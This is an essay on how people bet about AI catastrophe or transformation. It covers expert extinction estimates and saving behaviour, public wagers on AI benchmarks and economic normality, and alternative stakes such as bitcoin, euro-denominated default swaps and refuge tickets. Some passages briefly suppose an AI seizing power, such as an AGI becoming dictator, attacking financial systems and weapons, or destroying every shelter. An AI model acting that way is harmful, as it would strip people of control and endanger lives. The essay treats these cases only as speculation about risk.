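Six AI safety experts answered similar questions for Business Insider. The table combines their answers from Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish account of the same report.

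| Expert | Chance of an AI catastrophe or extinction | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Has paid in nothing for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
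| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Possible, no figure given | Has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy puts the chance of the world ending at 99.9% within a century, and Soares puts it at 50% within a decade. If the danger is spread evenly over time, both estimates come to about 6.7% a year, which gives the world about a 25% chance of lasting another twenty years. Yet Yampolskiy saves as much as he can and Soares has stopped saving, so an onlooker could not infer their forecasts from how much they save.

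The model that Augenblick and colleagues use roughly shows how much a pessimist should save. A person divides her money between spending now and spending after the dangerous period, and weights the later spending by q, her probability that the world survives. Under logarithmic utility, she saves a fraction q / (1 + q) of her money. She saves half if she is sure the world will survive and a fifth if she gives it a 25% chance. Someone who thinks the Rapture is 98.6% likely still saves 1.4%, and only someone certain of the end saves nothing. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that even a 0.1% chance of surviving is a chance of being poor. That is a good reason to save something, but in this model it justifies saving only about 0.1% of his money. The 25% chance of surviving the next twenty years is a much stronger reason to save.

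Other motives can outweigh the forecast. Gleave saves more because he may be unable to earn a living once AI can do his job, and he has bought shares in companies that would profit if that happened. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about retirement saving because AI will bring abundance, so someone with no retirement savings could be an optimist. Having retirement savings doesn't prove optimism either. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that an American Roth retirement account beats a taxable savings account even for someone who is sure the world will end by 2030, because the saver can still take the money out. Another contributor still saves for retirement but spends more freely and donates only to work on preventing catastrophes, changes that Bloom's question about retirement would not have revealed.

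The Adventists in the 2011 experiment resemble AI pessimists more closely than Camping's followers do. On average, they put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40%. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.1% in any four weeks, which would add less than one cent to a $7 cutoff. Believing that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone within ten years would add about four cents. If Augenblick and colleagues had run the experiment at an AI safety conference, they would probably have found no effect, even if everyone there sincerely believed in the risk.

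With a longer wait, the belief would noticeably affect how much money people ask for, but other explanations would also become more plausible. Over ten years, the same pessimist should want twice as much as someone who is sure of survival. But a person who doesn't fear AI and discounts the future by an extra 7% a year would want almost exactly the same sum. Impatience would have had to be absurdly strong to explain the refusals in 2011, while ordinary impatience is enough to explain such a difference over the years that prepaid bets about AI usually run.

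## Can the bet be settled before money loses its value?

Unlike Camping's followers, whose date was less than two weeks away, AI pessimists rarely have a date for the catastrophe, but they can bet on events they expect to see before it. An *early indicator* is an event that people can check before the catastrophe or transformation, and that makes it more or less likely. For example, a participant in a 2026 online discussion of these bets was willing to bet that AI would cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. That is about 80 deaths in a world of eight billion, so the winner would almost certainly be alive to collect, but 80 deaths are very far from extinction.

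Suppose the pessimist and the optimist from the earlier example, who put extinction at 60% and 1%, bet on an indicator. They agree that if extinction is coming, the indicator has a 90% chance of occurring before it, and that otherwise the indicator has a 40% chance of occurring. The pessimist then gives the indicator a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% chance, and the optimist gives it a 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 40.5% chance. Both would bet on it at even odds, and whoever wins can spend the money.

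The optimist and the pessimist disagree only slightly less about the indicator than about extinction. Their forecasts are 50 percentage points apart on the indicator (40% and 90%) and 59 points apart on extinction. The result would also do little to settle their disagreement about extinction. If the indicator occurs, the optimist pays, but his estimate of extinction rises only from 1% to 2.2%. If it does not occur, the pessimist loses the bet but still puts extinction at 20%.

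Settling early also doesn't help a winner who waits to spend the money. A pessimist who would save her winnings for old age benefits from them only if extinction never comes. Assuming it never comes, she gives the indicator a 40% chance, as the optimist does. If he also cares only about that case, they have no disagreement to bet on.

The parties often disagree about what an indicator means as well as how likely it is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take decades without expecting slow progress on *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They may think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. A bet on benchmarks could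 not settle their disagreement.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu offer

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, they wanted 3:1 odds in their favour, so they would risk $1 to win $3.

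Barnett later went back over the seven thresholds and was shocked by how poorly he had chosen most of them.

| Threshold | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | The trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | They would easily lose if computing power kept doubling every six months for another 3.5 years |
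| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS | Incorrect code could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that washes, unloads and stacks dishes at close to human speed without breaking any | He still thought they were right about this one |
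| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. These odds implied a 50% chance that at least two thresholds would be met by the 2026 deadline and a 75% chance by the 2030 one. One reader objected that he could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet, since the post had given dangerous AI only about a 30% chance. Barnett replied that the thresholds were well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be that close should consider them much more likely to be met. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a better than one-in-four chance of winning to come out ahead on average.

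Other readers complained that money would be worth little to them if they won. This did not worry Helm-Burger, because he was betting only on "frightening progress" towards an AI takeover and wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously. Another reader called a 33% return over nearly eight years worse than an index fund. That comparison is fair if the stakes are held in escrow, but a bettor who pays only after losing can keep his money invested until then. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

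The winners won more than two years before the first deadline, while money was worth as much to them as ever. In 2022, after a breakthrough on MATH, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software to solve. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

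The concessions did not depend on a formal count of the thresholds. In February 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the pair an 8% chance of being right about 2026. About three years after the original offer, a reader found that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics thresholds but not the ones for the robot and the self-driving car. Deciding whether any company had crossed the training threshold would require estimating what the hardware would have cost to rent.

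### High scores in an ordinary economy

When Barnett accepted the bets, he wrote that there was "a huge gap" between AI performing well on benchmarks and having a large effect on the economy. He and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because a bet on economic growth would have been useless to people who expect a sudden takeoff. Those people think AI might have almost no economic effect until shortly before it takes over.

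The gap turned out to be real. American unemployment was about 4% in 2024, the year after both men conceded. Output per hour of work grew by 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). That is a noticeable improvement if it lasts, but far short of an industrial revolution.

Losing changed Barnett's mind, though less than some readers thought it should. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. For AI that radically transforms human life, it moved from about 2070 to 2047. One reader argued that he should now accept the original post's forecast of dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed because regulation or war could delay the transformation for years after the software became impressive.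 He considered the benchmarks useful evidence, but much more of progress in software than of change in the world.

A catastrophe could also arrive before an indicator does. One reader suggested that an AGI might become dictator of every country while still unable to wash dishes. Someone replied by asking how an AI would take over the world without physical abilities, but conceded that an AI that could only operate a computer might attack financial systems, computer networks and computer-operated weapons. The original poster agreed that an AI could be extremely good at software engineering while understanding video and physical objects little better than AI did in 2022. Anyone who expects this kind of AI would do better to bet on software skills than on robots or cars.

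Another reader offered to take the 2030 bet on the condition that it be cancelled if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether OpenAI had already done so by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and the reader wasn't sure. The condition was reasonable, since a slowdown could make a bettor lose without having misjudged the technology, but it would also have let the two sides dispute whether a deliberate slowdown had happened.

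### Freddie deBoer's normal economy

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically "normal" on 14 February 2029. He wanted economic measures because terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*). Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces all 17 of his conditions, and deBoer loses if any of them fails. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35%, and median household income must not have fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean.

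Alexander declined the three-year deadline. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game", he answered, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He expected AGI in the early 2030s and thought it might then take a few years to affect the economy that much. The two had not agreed on terms by 18 February, when deBoer complained in an interview that believers in AI make an extravagant claim and then retreat to a weaker one, according to TBPN Digest.

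The complaint is unfair to Alexander if he believes what he later published. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after that, because companies adopt technology slowly and regulation may get in the way. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge jobs by early 2036 is at most about 27%. He could sincerely expect AGI soon and still think deBoer would win a three-year bet. The 2036 version would also be a poor bet for him at even odds, unless he expected a smaller disruption to break one of the conditions.

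A smaller disruption might well settle the bet while money still has value. DeBoer loses if any single occupational category loses half its jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the figures, uses some very narrow categories. Kling thought this condition rash, and a trader on Manifold pointed to interpreters and translators as one vulnerable group. In April 2026, traders gave the condition a 71% chance of holding, the lowest probability shown for any of the 17 conditions in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*. DeBoer would lose his bet about the whole economy if translators lost half their jobs, even if everyone else carried on as before.

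DeBoer's chances also depend on the number of conditions. Seventeen independent conditions that were each 90% likely to hold would all hold only about 17% of the time. But economic conditions tend to fail together, which raises the chance that all of them hold. In February, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning, close to Kling's estimate of 60%. Kling favoured deBoer to win in 2029 but still rejected deBoer's scepticism, because he expected many or all of the conditions to fail within six or eight years.

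Many people told deBoer that 18% unemployment was absurdly high. He replied in a comment on Kling's post that the rate had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had struggled to find limits that some other catastrophe would not break. With lower limits, AI's effects would have shown up sooner, but he would also have been more likely to lose because of a pandemic or a financial crisis.

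Money would still be useful to most people even if these limits were broken. Presumably each side would stake $5,000, since deBoer named no other odds. The table applies the break-even formula to a bettor on Alexander's side with logarithmic utility. It assumes that losing a job halves a worker's consumption and that household incomes otherwise follow the mean or the median.

| What has happened when the bet pays | k | Belief needed at even odds |
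|---|---|---|
| Unemployment has risen from 4% to 18%, and the bettor is a typical worker | 1.14 | 47% |
| A professional worker had a 35% chance of losing her job | 1.35 | 43% |
| Median income has fallen 40% against a mean that has not changed, and the bettor has the median income | 1.67 | 38% |
| The same, but the mean has risen 35% | 1.23 | 45% |
| Share income has risen 225%, and the bettor lives on it | 0.31 | 76% |

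In the fourth row, the economy has grown as much as deBoer's limit on GDP allows, but the median household is still 19% poorer than before. A person with an ordinary income would therefore value the winnings more than usual, and could accept the bet even with a chance of winning below 50%. By the same calculation, if deBoer had the median income and the mean had not changed, he would have to pay $5,000 when he could least afford it, and should refuse even odds unless he thought his chance of losing was below 38%. Only the investor in the last row would value money less when she wins.

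The parties to DeBoer's bet check its conditions only on 14 February 2029, so a believer who was right in 2027 would wait two years to be paid. By then the economy might have recovered, or something much worse might have happened. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring the losers to pay as soon as official figures show that the condition has been met. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak has to be at least a year old, and a rebound from a recession does not count.

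The implied probability is 20%. If the winners' consumption had also risen by 15%, k would be about 0.87, and they would have to put the probability at about 22% to break even. This correction is small compared with the one in Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, where k could be as low as 1/4 after a fourfold boom. But MacAskill's $40,000 would go to a charity that works on AI safety or reducing extinction risk. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return may come before growth speeds up, the charity could receive the money too late to do much with it.

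### Waiting for a forecasting site

Vasco Grilo, who made the prepaid bet with Colbourn, also has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. In one version, both sides would accept the forecasting site Metaculus's ruling on whether superintelligent AI had arrived by the end of 2028. Grilo considered the bet neutral for someone who saw a 50% chance of that, provided that each side was equally likely to pay if it lost and that a donation would do as much good whether or not the AI had arrived.

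One reader doubted that many people with such short timelines would accept the bet. He imagined a superintelligence that is built in 2027 and quietly does harder and harder work until people recognise it in 2030. The believer would be right about the technology and still lose the bet. Metaculus might also close or reword the question. These risks mostly hurt the believer, who wins only if the AI arrives, Metaculus recognises it in time and Grilo can still pay. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if the question changed, which deals with rewording but not with late recognition.

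A second reader thought that by the time Metaculus ruled, people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety, so winnings would do less good than the same money would have done earlier. He asked whether Grilo would take a similar bet on nuclear war if he thought war was 60% likely within three years. Grilo thought the moment of the ruling would be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when people could still reduce the expected damage. He also argued that donors should move money between causes until a dollar does equal good in every future. The reader answered that charitable giving is extremely far from this ideal.

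Grilo is right that money need not become useless as soon as a website changes its ruling, but the reader claimed only that it would do less good, which is enough to change the odds. Suppose a donation after the ruling does k times as much good as one before it. At even odds, someone betting that the AI will arrive in time breaks even if she thinks the probability is 1 / (1 + k). That is 67% if the later donation does half as much good, and 91% if it does a tenth as much. Grilo offered to move the deadline to suit the other side, so a believer could choose a year by which she is that confident the AI will have arrived. This works as long as k is above zero and her forecast ever gets that high.

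Another reader wanted to combine an early indicator with prepayment. He proposed that Grilo send him $50,000 at once and receive $75,000 if AI could not do the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. He chose engineers because he wanted a milestone that would come while people could still intervene. Grilo refused partly because $50,000 was a large share of his savings. He also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then. He doubted only that this would make the economy grow explosively, so the bet would not have tested their disagreement.

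Grilo suggested betting on American unemployment instead, and thought there was less than a one-third chance that it would exceed 8% in 2027. That measure is closer to what he doubts, but a recession unrelated to AI could also push the rate that high.

### Betting on protective laws

Most early indicators in these bets are signs of danger, so the pessimist gets paid when she seems less likely to live to spend the money. In 2026, Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet on good news instead. They could bet that the United States will enact a federal moratorium on data centres by 2030, or that it will sign a serious agreement with China on the most powerful AI. If the pessimist wins such a bet, she is more likely to live to spend the money, and if she loses, she gives up money she was less likely to need.

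Suppose a pessimist and an ordinary trader both give a moratorium a 20% chance of passing. The pessimist thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 40% chance if it does not. She is saving for a time after her survival is settled, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the moratorium passes, and k is 2. She therefore breaks even betting on the moratorium at an implied probability of 33.3%, like the translator who bet on AI as insurance. The trader values money equally either way and will bet against the moratorium at any implied probability above 20%.

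They settle on 25%, with her $100 against his $300. In plain dollars, she expects to lose 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300 = $20, and he expects to gain the same amount. But if she counts only dollars that she will live to use, she expects to gain:

0.2 × 0.8 × $300 − 0.8 × 0.4 × $100 = $16

Each is better off by their own estimate, although they agree about the policy. Lermen points out that the person betting against the pessimist doesn't have to want faster AI and can simply be forecasting the vote. Someone who expected faster AI to bring enormous wealth that money could buy would have an additional reason to take that side.

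On a prediction market, the pessimist has to pay for her side of the bet at the start, so her gain depends on what she would otherwise do with the $100. If she would have saved it, it was worth only 0.2 × 0.8 × $100 + 0.8 × 0.4 × $100 = $48 to her, and the bet raises that to 0.2 × 0.8 × $400 = $64. If she could have spent it immediately on something worth the full $100 to her, the bet leaves her worse off. One reader made the same point about campaigners, who can't spend money on their campaign while it is held in a market.

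The price also no longer reflects only what traders believe about the policy. Enough pessimists like her could push it towards 33%, and a newspaper that reported it as the market's forecast would be reporting their fear of AI as well as their view of Congress.

Another reader wondered whether observers could use this distortion to estimate how worried people are, by checking how often markets overprice protective policies. The observers would need many settled markets and confidence that the prices were otherwise accurate. Even then, they would learn only by how much bettors think a policy multiplies the chance of survival. A pessimist who thinks a moratorium would raise her chance from 1% to 2% also has a k of 2, so she bets like the woman in the example, who thinks it would raise hers from 40% to 80%.

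Betting on a law also gives people a reason to influence it. One reader warned that a pessimist who bets $100 on a moratorium has offered a $100 bounty to anyone who can block it. In the example, the trader's incentive to block it is $400, because he gains $100 if the moratorium fails and loses $300 if it passes. The pessimist has the same incentive to get it passed, but she probably wanted that already, while the trader may have had no opinion before he bet. A few hundred dollars won't turn anyone into a lobbyist, but a market with millions of dollars at stake might. If the people betting against the moratorium had more influence over Congress, the pessimists would have given these stronger opponents a financial reason to fight harder.

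Lermen mainly considered what money could buy for its owner. A pessimist who wants to spend the money on reducing the risk from AI may not know which side of the bet to take. One reader argued that her money may do little good if excellent policies pass, because the danger is over, or if nothing comes close to passing, because the effort is hopeless. It does the most good in between, when a decent law passes but leaves work to do, or when a law narrowly fails.

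Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to her after a decent law or a narrow failure, 0.2 after an excellent law, and 0.1 when the cause is lost. If a law passes, she thinks it is equally likely to be excellent or decent, so a dollar is worth 0.6 on average. If she thinks a failed law has a 70% chance of failing narrowly, a dollar is worth 0.73 on average after a failure. Then k is 0.6/0.73, or about 0.82, and she has a reason to bet against the law she wants. If she lowers that chance to 20%, a dollar is worth 0.28 after a failure, k rises to about 2.1, and she should bet for the law.

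Good policy could make money less valuable even to a selfish bettor. Another reader imagined that a pause gives researchers time to make superintelligent AI safe, and that the AI then makes everyone so rich that only a few prestigious goods are scarce. The pessimist would survive to collect her winnings but have little use for them.

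## Can the stake be something other than ordinary money?

If a dollar may be worth less to the winner, the parties can stake something else. The simplest substitute is an inflation-adjusted dollar, which Caplan and Karnofsky used. Their bet showed that this protects the winner if the currency loses value, but not if abundance makes money less useful.

Indexing also works badly when prices rise very fast. Suppose the parties index a stake to prices until the day the result becomes clear, and the loser then has three months to pay. If prices rise by 50% a month, the payment will arrive worth only 30% of what it should be in real terms.

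After a transformation, bettors might even dispute which price index is right. Suppose a household always spends half its income on housing and half on digital services, and AI makes housing ten times as expensive and services a hundred times cheaper. An index based on what the household used to buy rises about fivefold, so a $100 stake becomes $500. An index based on what it buys afterwards falls to about a fiftieth of its earlier level, so the stake becomes $2. Statisticians often compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two, which gives $32. Bettors who expect upheaval should therefore agree on the formula as well as the principle of indexing the stake. No formula can measure how the price has changed for something nobody could buy before, such as a drug that stops ageing.

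### One bitcoin against a million dollars

On 16 March 2023, James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user, offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. The blog post *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars* explains that this was a joke, because if Medlock lost, he would pay in dollars that were no longer worth much.

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, accepted the next day but changed the stakes. Under his terms, reproduced on the website Flux, he would stake $1 million against Medlock's one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, for 90 days. The terms also called for a custodian "who will still be there" if the dollar collapsed. According to BitDegree, a cryptocurrency site, Srinivasan would get both stakes if bitcoin had reached $1 million by 17 June, and otherwise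 Medlock would. Srinivasan's million would be in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.

Staking a bitcoin addressed the flaw in Medlock's offer, since Srinivasan's prize might keep its value if the dollar did not. But it made the odds hard to interpret. At the prices of the day, Srinivasan risked $1 million to win $26,000, an implied probability of 97.5%. Yet if he won, the bitcoin would by definition be worth $1 million. If bitcoin soared while the dollar kept its value, he would have won as much as he risked, so his break-even probability would be 50%. If the dollar collapsed and bitcoin kept its purchasing power, he would have won what $26,000 bought when he made the bet, so his break-even probability would be 97.5%. Since he was warning that the dollar would collapse, 97.5% fits his argument better.

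Even someone that sure would have done better by buying bitcoin, whether he won or lost the bet, unless bitcoin became worthless. Srinivasan's $1 million would have bought about 38 bitcoins. Winning the bet would have left him with one bitcoin and $1 million in tokens, together worth two bitcoins, and losing would have left him with nothing. The bet therefore made sense only if he wanted something other than profit.

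Quartz pointed out that the bet technically depended only on the price of bitcoin, not on inflation. Economists often define hyperinflation as prices rising by at least 50% a month. At that rate, prices would have risen 3.4-fold in three months, and a bitcoin that kept its purchasing power would have cost about $88,000, so Srinivasan would have lost despite being right about hyperinflation. He could also have won if a mania had driven up the price of bitcoin while consumer prices hardly moved. The prize did not have to be the test as well, so Medlock could have staked a bitcoin on the official inflation figures instead.

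They closed the bet on 2 May, 45 days early. According to The Block's *Balaji loses $1 million bitcoin bet as U.S. dollar fails to collapse*, Srinivasan paid Medlock $500,000 and split another $1 million between the charity GiveDirectly and Chaincode Labs, a bitcoin research centre. Paying was easy because the dollar was still sound, and nobody found out whether a custodian could have delivered the bitcoin to Srinivasan after a collapse.

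### Insuring against an American default in euros

Professional investors face the same problem when they insure against a default by the US government. They use *credit default swaps*, in which a buyer pays a regular premium and a seller compensates the buyer if a borrower fails to pay its debts. A buyer who insured US debt in dollars might be paid just after the default had lowered the dollar's value. Most swaps on US debt therefore pay in euros, according to the Chicago Fed's *What Does the CDS Market Imply for a U.S. Default?* (2023).

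The article estimates the probability of default by dividing the insurance premium by the payout. On 1 May 2023, while Congress was arguing over whether to raise the limit on government borrowing, a year's insurance cost $1.77 per $100 insured. After a default, the seller would have paid the difference between a bond's face value and the price of the cheapest eligible bond. That price was about $55 per $100 of face value, so the payout would have been about $45. Dividing 1.77 by 45 gives 3.9%, close to the article's more careful estimate of about 4%.

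The implied probability depends heavily on the size of the payout. In 2011, during a similar dispute, the premium was less than half as high, but the implied probability reached 6%. Bond prices were then closer to face value, so each contract would have paid much less. *The 2025 U.S. Debt Limit Through the Lens of Financial Markets* (Benzoni and Wernick, 2025) uses the same method and finds an implied probability of 1.1% in May 2025.

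The currency also changes the estimate. Suppose a default would make the dollar fall by 20% against the euro. The €45 payout would then buy 25% more dollars than before, so for someone who counts in dollars, the same premium implies a probability of 3.1% rather than 3.9%. As in the example of dollars and yen, nobody can tell from the premium alone which figure is right. The comparison between years in the Chicago Fed article assumes that investors' expectations about the exchange rate had not changed much. According to the article, a fairly small group of specialists also sets the price. During most weeks in late 2022, nobody traded the American contracts.

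When contracts on the same government's default pay in different currencies, the difference in their premiums reflects how investors expect a default to affect the exchange rate. In *Sovereign credit risk and exchange rates*, Augustin, Chernov and Song (2019) used these differences to study eurozone governments. They estimated the probability that the euro would be devalued within a week of a default and compared it with the probability implied by market prices.

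| Defaulting government | Estimated true probability of devaluation | Probability implied by prices | k that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core eurozone country | 42% | 90% | about 12 |
| Peripheral eurozone country | 2% | 55% | about 60 |

The last column comes from the break-even formula, with k now comparing a default that brings a devaluation with one that does not. Investors priced the contracts as if a dollar would be worth about 12 times as much to them if a core country's default brought down the euro. These figures depend on the researchers' model, and the last one is especially rough because the 2% is rounded. But the gaps are large enough to show that treating an implied probability as a forecast can be badly misleading. Prices exaggerated the danger here because investors wanted protection against it, whereas people would pay less for a bet on a boom because they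 would expect abundance if it paid out.

### When the payer fails too

A contract in euros is no use if its seller goes bankrupt. The Chicago Fed's estimates assume that sellers could still pay after an American default and that the financial system would still work. If buyers thought there was only an 80% chance of being paid, the estimated probability of default would rise from 3.9% to 4.9%, because the same premium would be worth paying only if default were more likely. Sellers can post collateral to reassure buyers, but this helps less if the collateral is the bonds that have just defaulted.

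*End-of-the-World Trade* (2008), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, is named after his term for a kind of insurance that almost nobody expected to collect. It would pay out only if about a third of Europe's leading companies with good credit ratings, or half of North America's, went bankrupt and defaulted. When MacKenzie asked an investment banker what might cause so many American defaults, the banker could think only of "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington".

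This insurance normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year for $10 million of cover. By November 2007, early in the financial crisis, the price had risen to between $20,000 and $30,000. If the seller were certain to pay in full, a premium of $2,500 would imply a catastrophe about once in 4,000 years, and $25,000 would imply one about once in 400 years. If the seller had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving to pay, $25,000 would imply one about once in 40 years. MacKenzie's buyers had no reason to expect the seller to survive, so no probability of catastrophe could explain why they paid.

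Traders bought the insurance for its benefits before any payout. Its price rose and fell with the credit markets, so it could offset losses on their other contracts while banks were still open. Banks also required traders to show that they had hedged a deal before recording a profit on it, and that profit counted towards the year's bonus. A trader could therefore gain from the insurance even though the firm that sold it would almost certainly be insolvent long before it had to pay.

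MacKenzie accepts that the crisis had made systemic failure more likely, but he attributes much of the rise in price to events within the market. Investors who had sold this insurance with borrowed money had to buy it back when its price rose, which pushed the price up further. At times, the price made sense only if one large company's default meant that almost all the others would default too.

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could likewise buy a similar contract cheaply and sell it once other people became frightened. This bet on other people's fear would pay only if they became frightened before the catastrophe. A bettor who wanted to benefit from the catastrophe itself would need to hold something useful before it began.

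### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such an asset in *Refuge Markets*. He imagined a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there at all times, so that somebody would be inside if disaster struck without warning. The operators would sell tradable tickets for the amateurs' places years in advance. A bettor who received a ticket as a stake would have to reach the refuge and get in, but would no longer depend on the loser's solvency or on any currency.

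Hanson mainly wanted the prices to forecast disasters. A refuge ticket would become more expensive if a disaster seemed more likely, but also if people became richer or interest rates changed. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he therefore suggests building, beside each refuge, a resort that is just as spartan but offers no protection. Traders would swap one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to get one refuge ticket would indicate the danger.

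Suppose a resort ticket costs $1,000, the chance of a disaster during the stay is 0.1%, and a typical buyer would value a place in the refuge at $1 million if the disaster came. The protection is worth 0.001 × $1 million = $1,000, so a refuge ticket costs $2,000, or two resort tickets. If it later costs four resort tickets, the chance of disaster has tripled to 0.3%, provided nothing else has changed. But an observer who thought buyers valued the place at $500,000 would infer chances of 0.2% and 0.6%, so people can tell from the ratio of ticket prices that the danger has tripled without knowing how large it is.

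Hanson thought the comparison would be most useful for choosing policies. Traders could buy some tickets valid only if a government began a programme, such as an attempt to cool the climate, and others valid only if it did not. If a refuge ticket traded for two resort tickets with the programme and four without it, traders would seem to think the programme reduced the danger.

One reader objected that in a crisis, people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson's reply to the general worry was that the prices work as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets. If traders put that chance at 50% with or without the programme, the ratios in the example fall from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 2.5, which still favour the programme. The ratios would mislead only if the programme affected whether the operators kept their word, so the reply is good for a climate policy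 but weaker for a policy that gave a government emergency powers. Someone who wants a ticket for protection, rather than for the evidence its price provides, would also care about losing half its value.

The tickets cannot measure the danger of a catastrophe that would also kill everyone inside the refuge. If an AI could find and destroy every shelter, a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, however likely that catastrophe was. A policy that replaced survivable disasters with unsurvivable ones would lower the ratio and look like an improvement. Hanson suggested refuges with different levels of protection, so that ticket prices could show how severe traders expected disasters to be, but those prices still would not reflect the danger of a disaster that no one in any refuge would survive.

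The cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales would not cover the whole cost, so somebody would have to subsidise the scheme for the sake of the information and humanity's better chance of survival.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post on Hanson's idea, accepts that some markets might survive a catastrophe. Its main objection is that people are very irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct this. In an ordinary market, people who make bad forecasts soon lose money. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who believes it impossible has an even chance of selling insurance against it for 69 years without paying a claim.

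### Stakes that grow with the economy

A refuge ticket would be a poor prize after a peaceful boom, because nobody would need to hide. A winner who had become rich would need a larger prize, which the parties could arrange by staking something that grows with the economy. Suppose that in his bet with Karnofsky, Caplan had staked $5,000 adjusted for world product rather than consumer prices. The table is again based on logarithmic utility, no growth if neither threshold is crossed, and consumption that moves with world product. It shows the prize as the amount of money that would matter as much to Karnofsky without a boom or collapse.

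| | Fourfold boom | Fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1/4 | 2 |
| Value of $5,000 indexed to prices | $1,250 | $10,000 |
| Belief needed to break even | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Payment indexed to world product | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| Value of that payment | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Belief needed to break even | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The larger payment after a boom offsets the fall in k, and the smaller payment after a collapse offsets the rise in k, so the implied probability of 16.7% is the right break-even figure in both cases. Caplan would owe $20,000 after a boom, but under the same assumptions he would be four times as rich.

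Shares in AI companies would be easier to hand over than a claim on world product, and they might rise enough to matter to a rich winner. If a share's price rose fiftyfold after inflation while the winner's consumption rose tenfold, the share would be worth five times as much to her as before. But competition could keep AI companies' profits low even if AI transformed the economy, or the bettors might pick the wrong company. Someone who expects these shares to soar can also buy them herself, as Srinivasan could have bought bitcoin, so a bet is useful to her only if it offers better terms than the stock market. She should also ask the sceptic to place the shares in escrow at the start, because a sceptic who promised shares he didn't own might be unable to buy them after a fiftyfold rise.

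The parties could stake computing power, which might be especially useful to someone who wants to run AI systems for research. They should promise a fraction of a data centre's output rather than a fixed number of calculations. If the price of a calculation halved every year, a fixed number worth $1,000 today would be worth about $1 in ten years.

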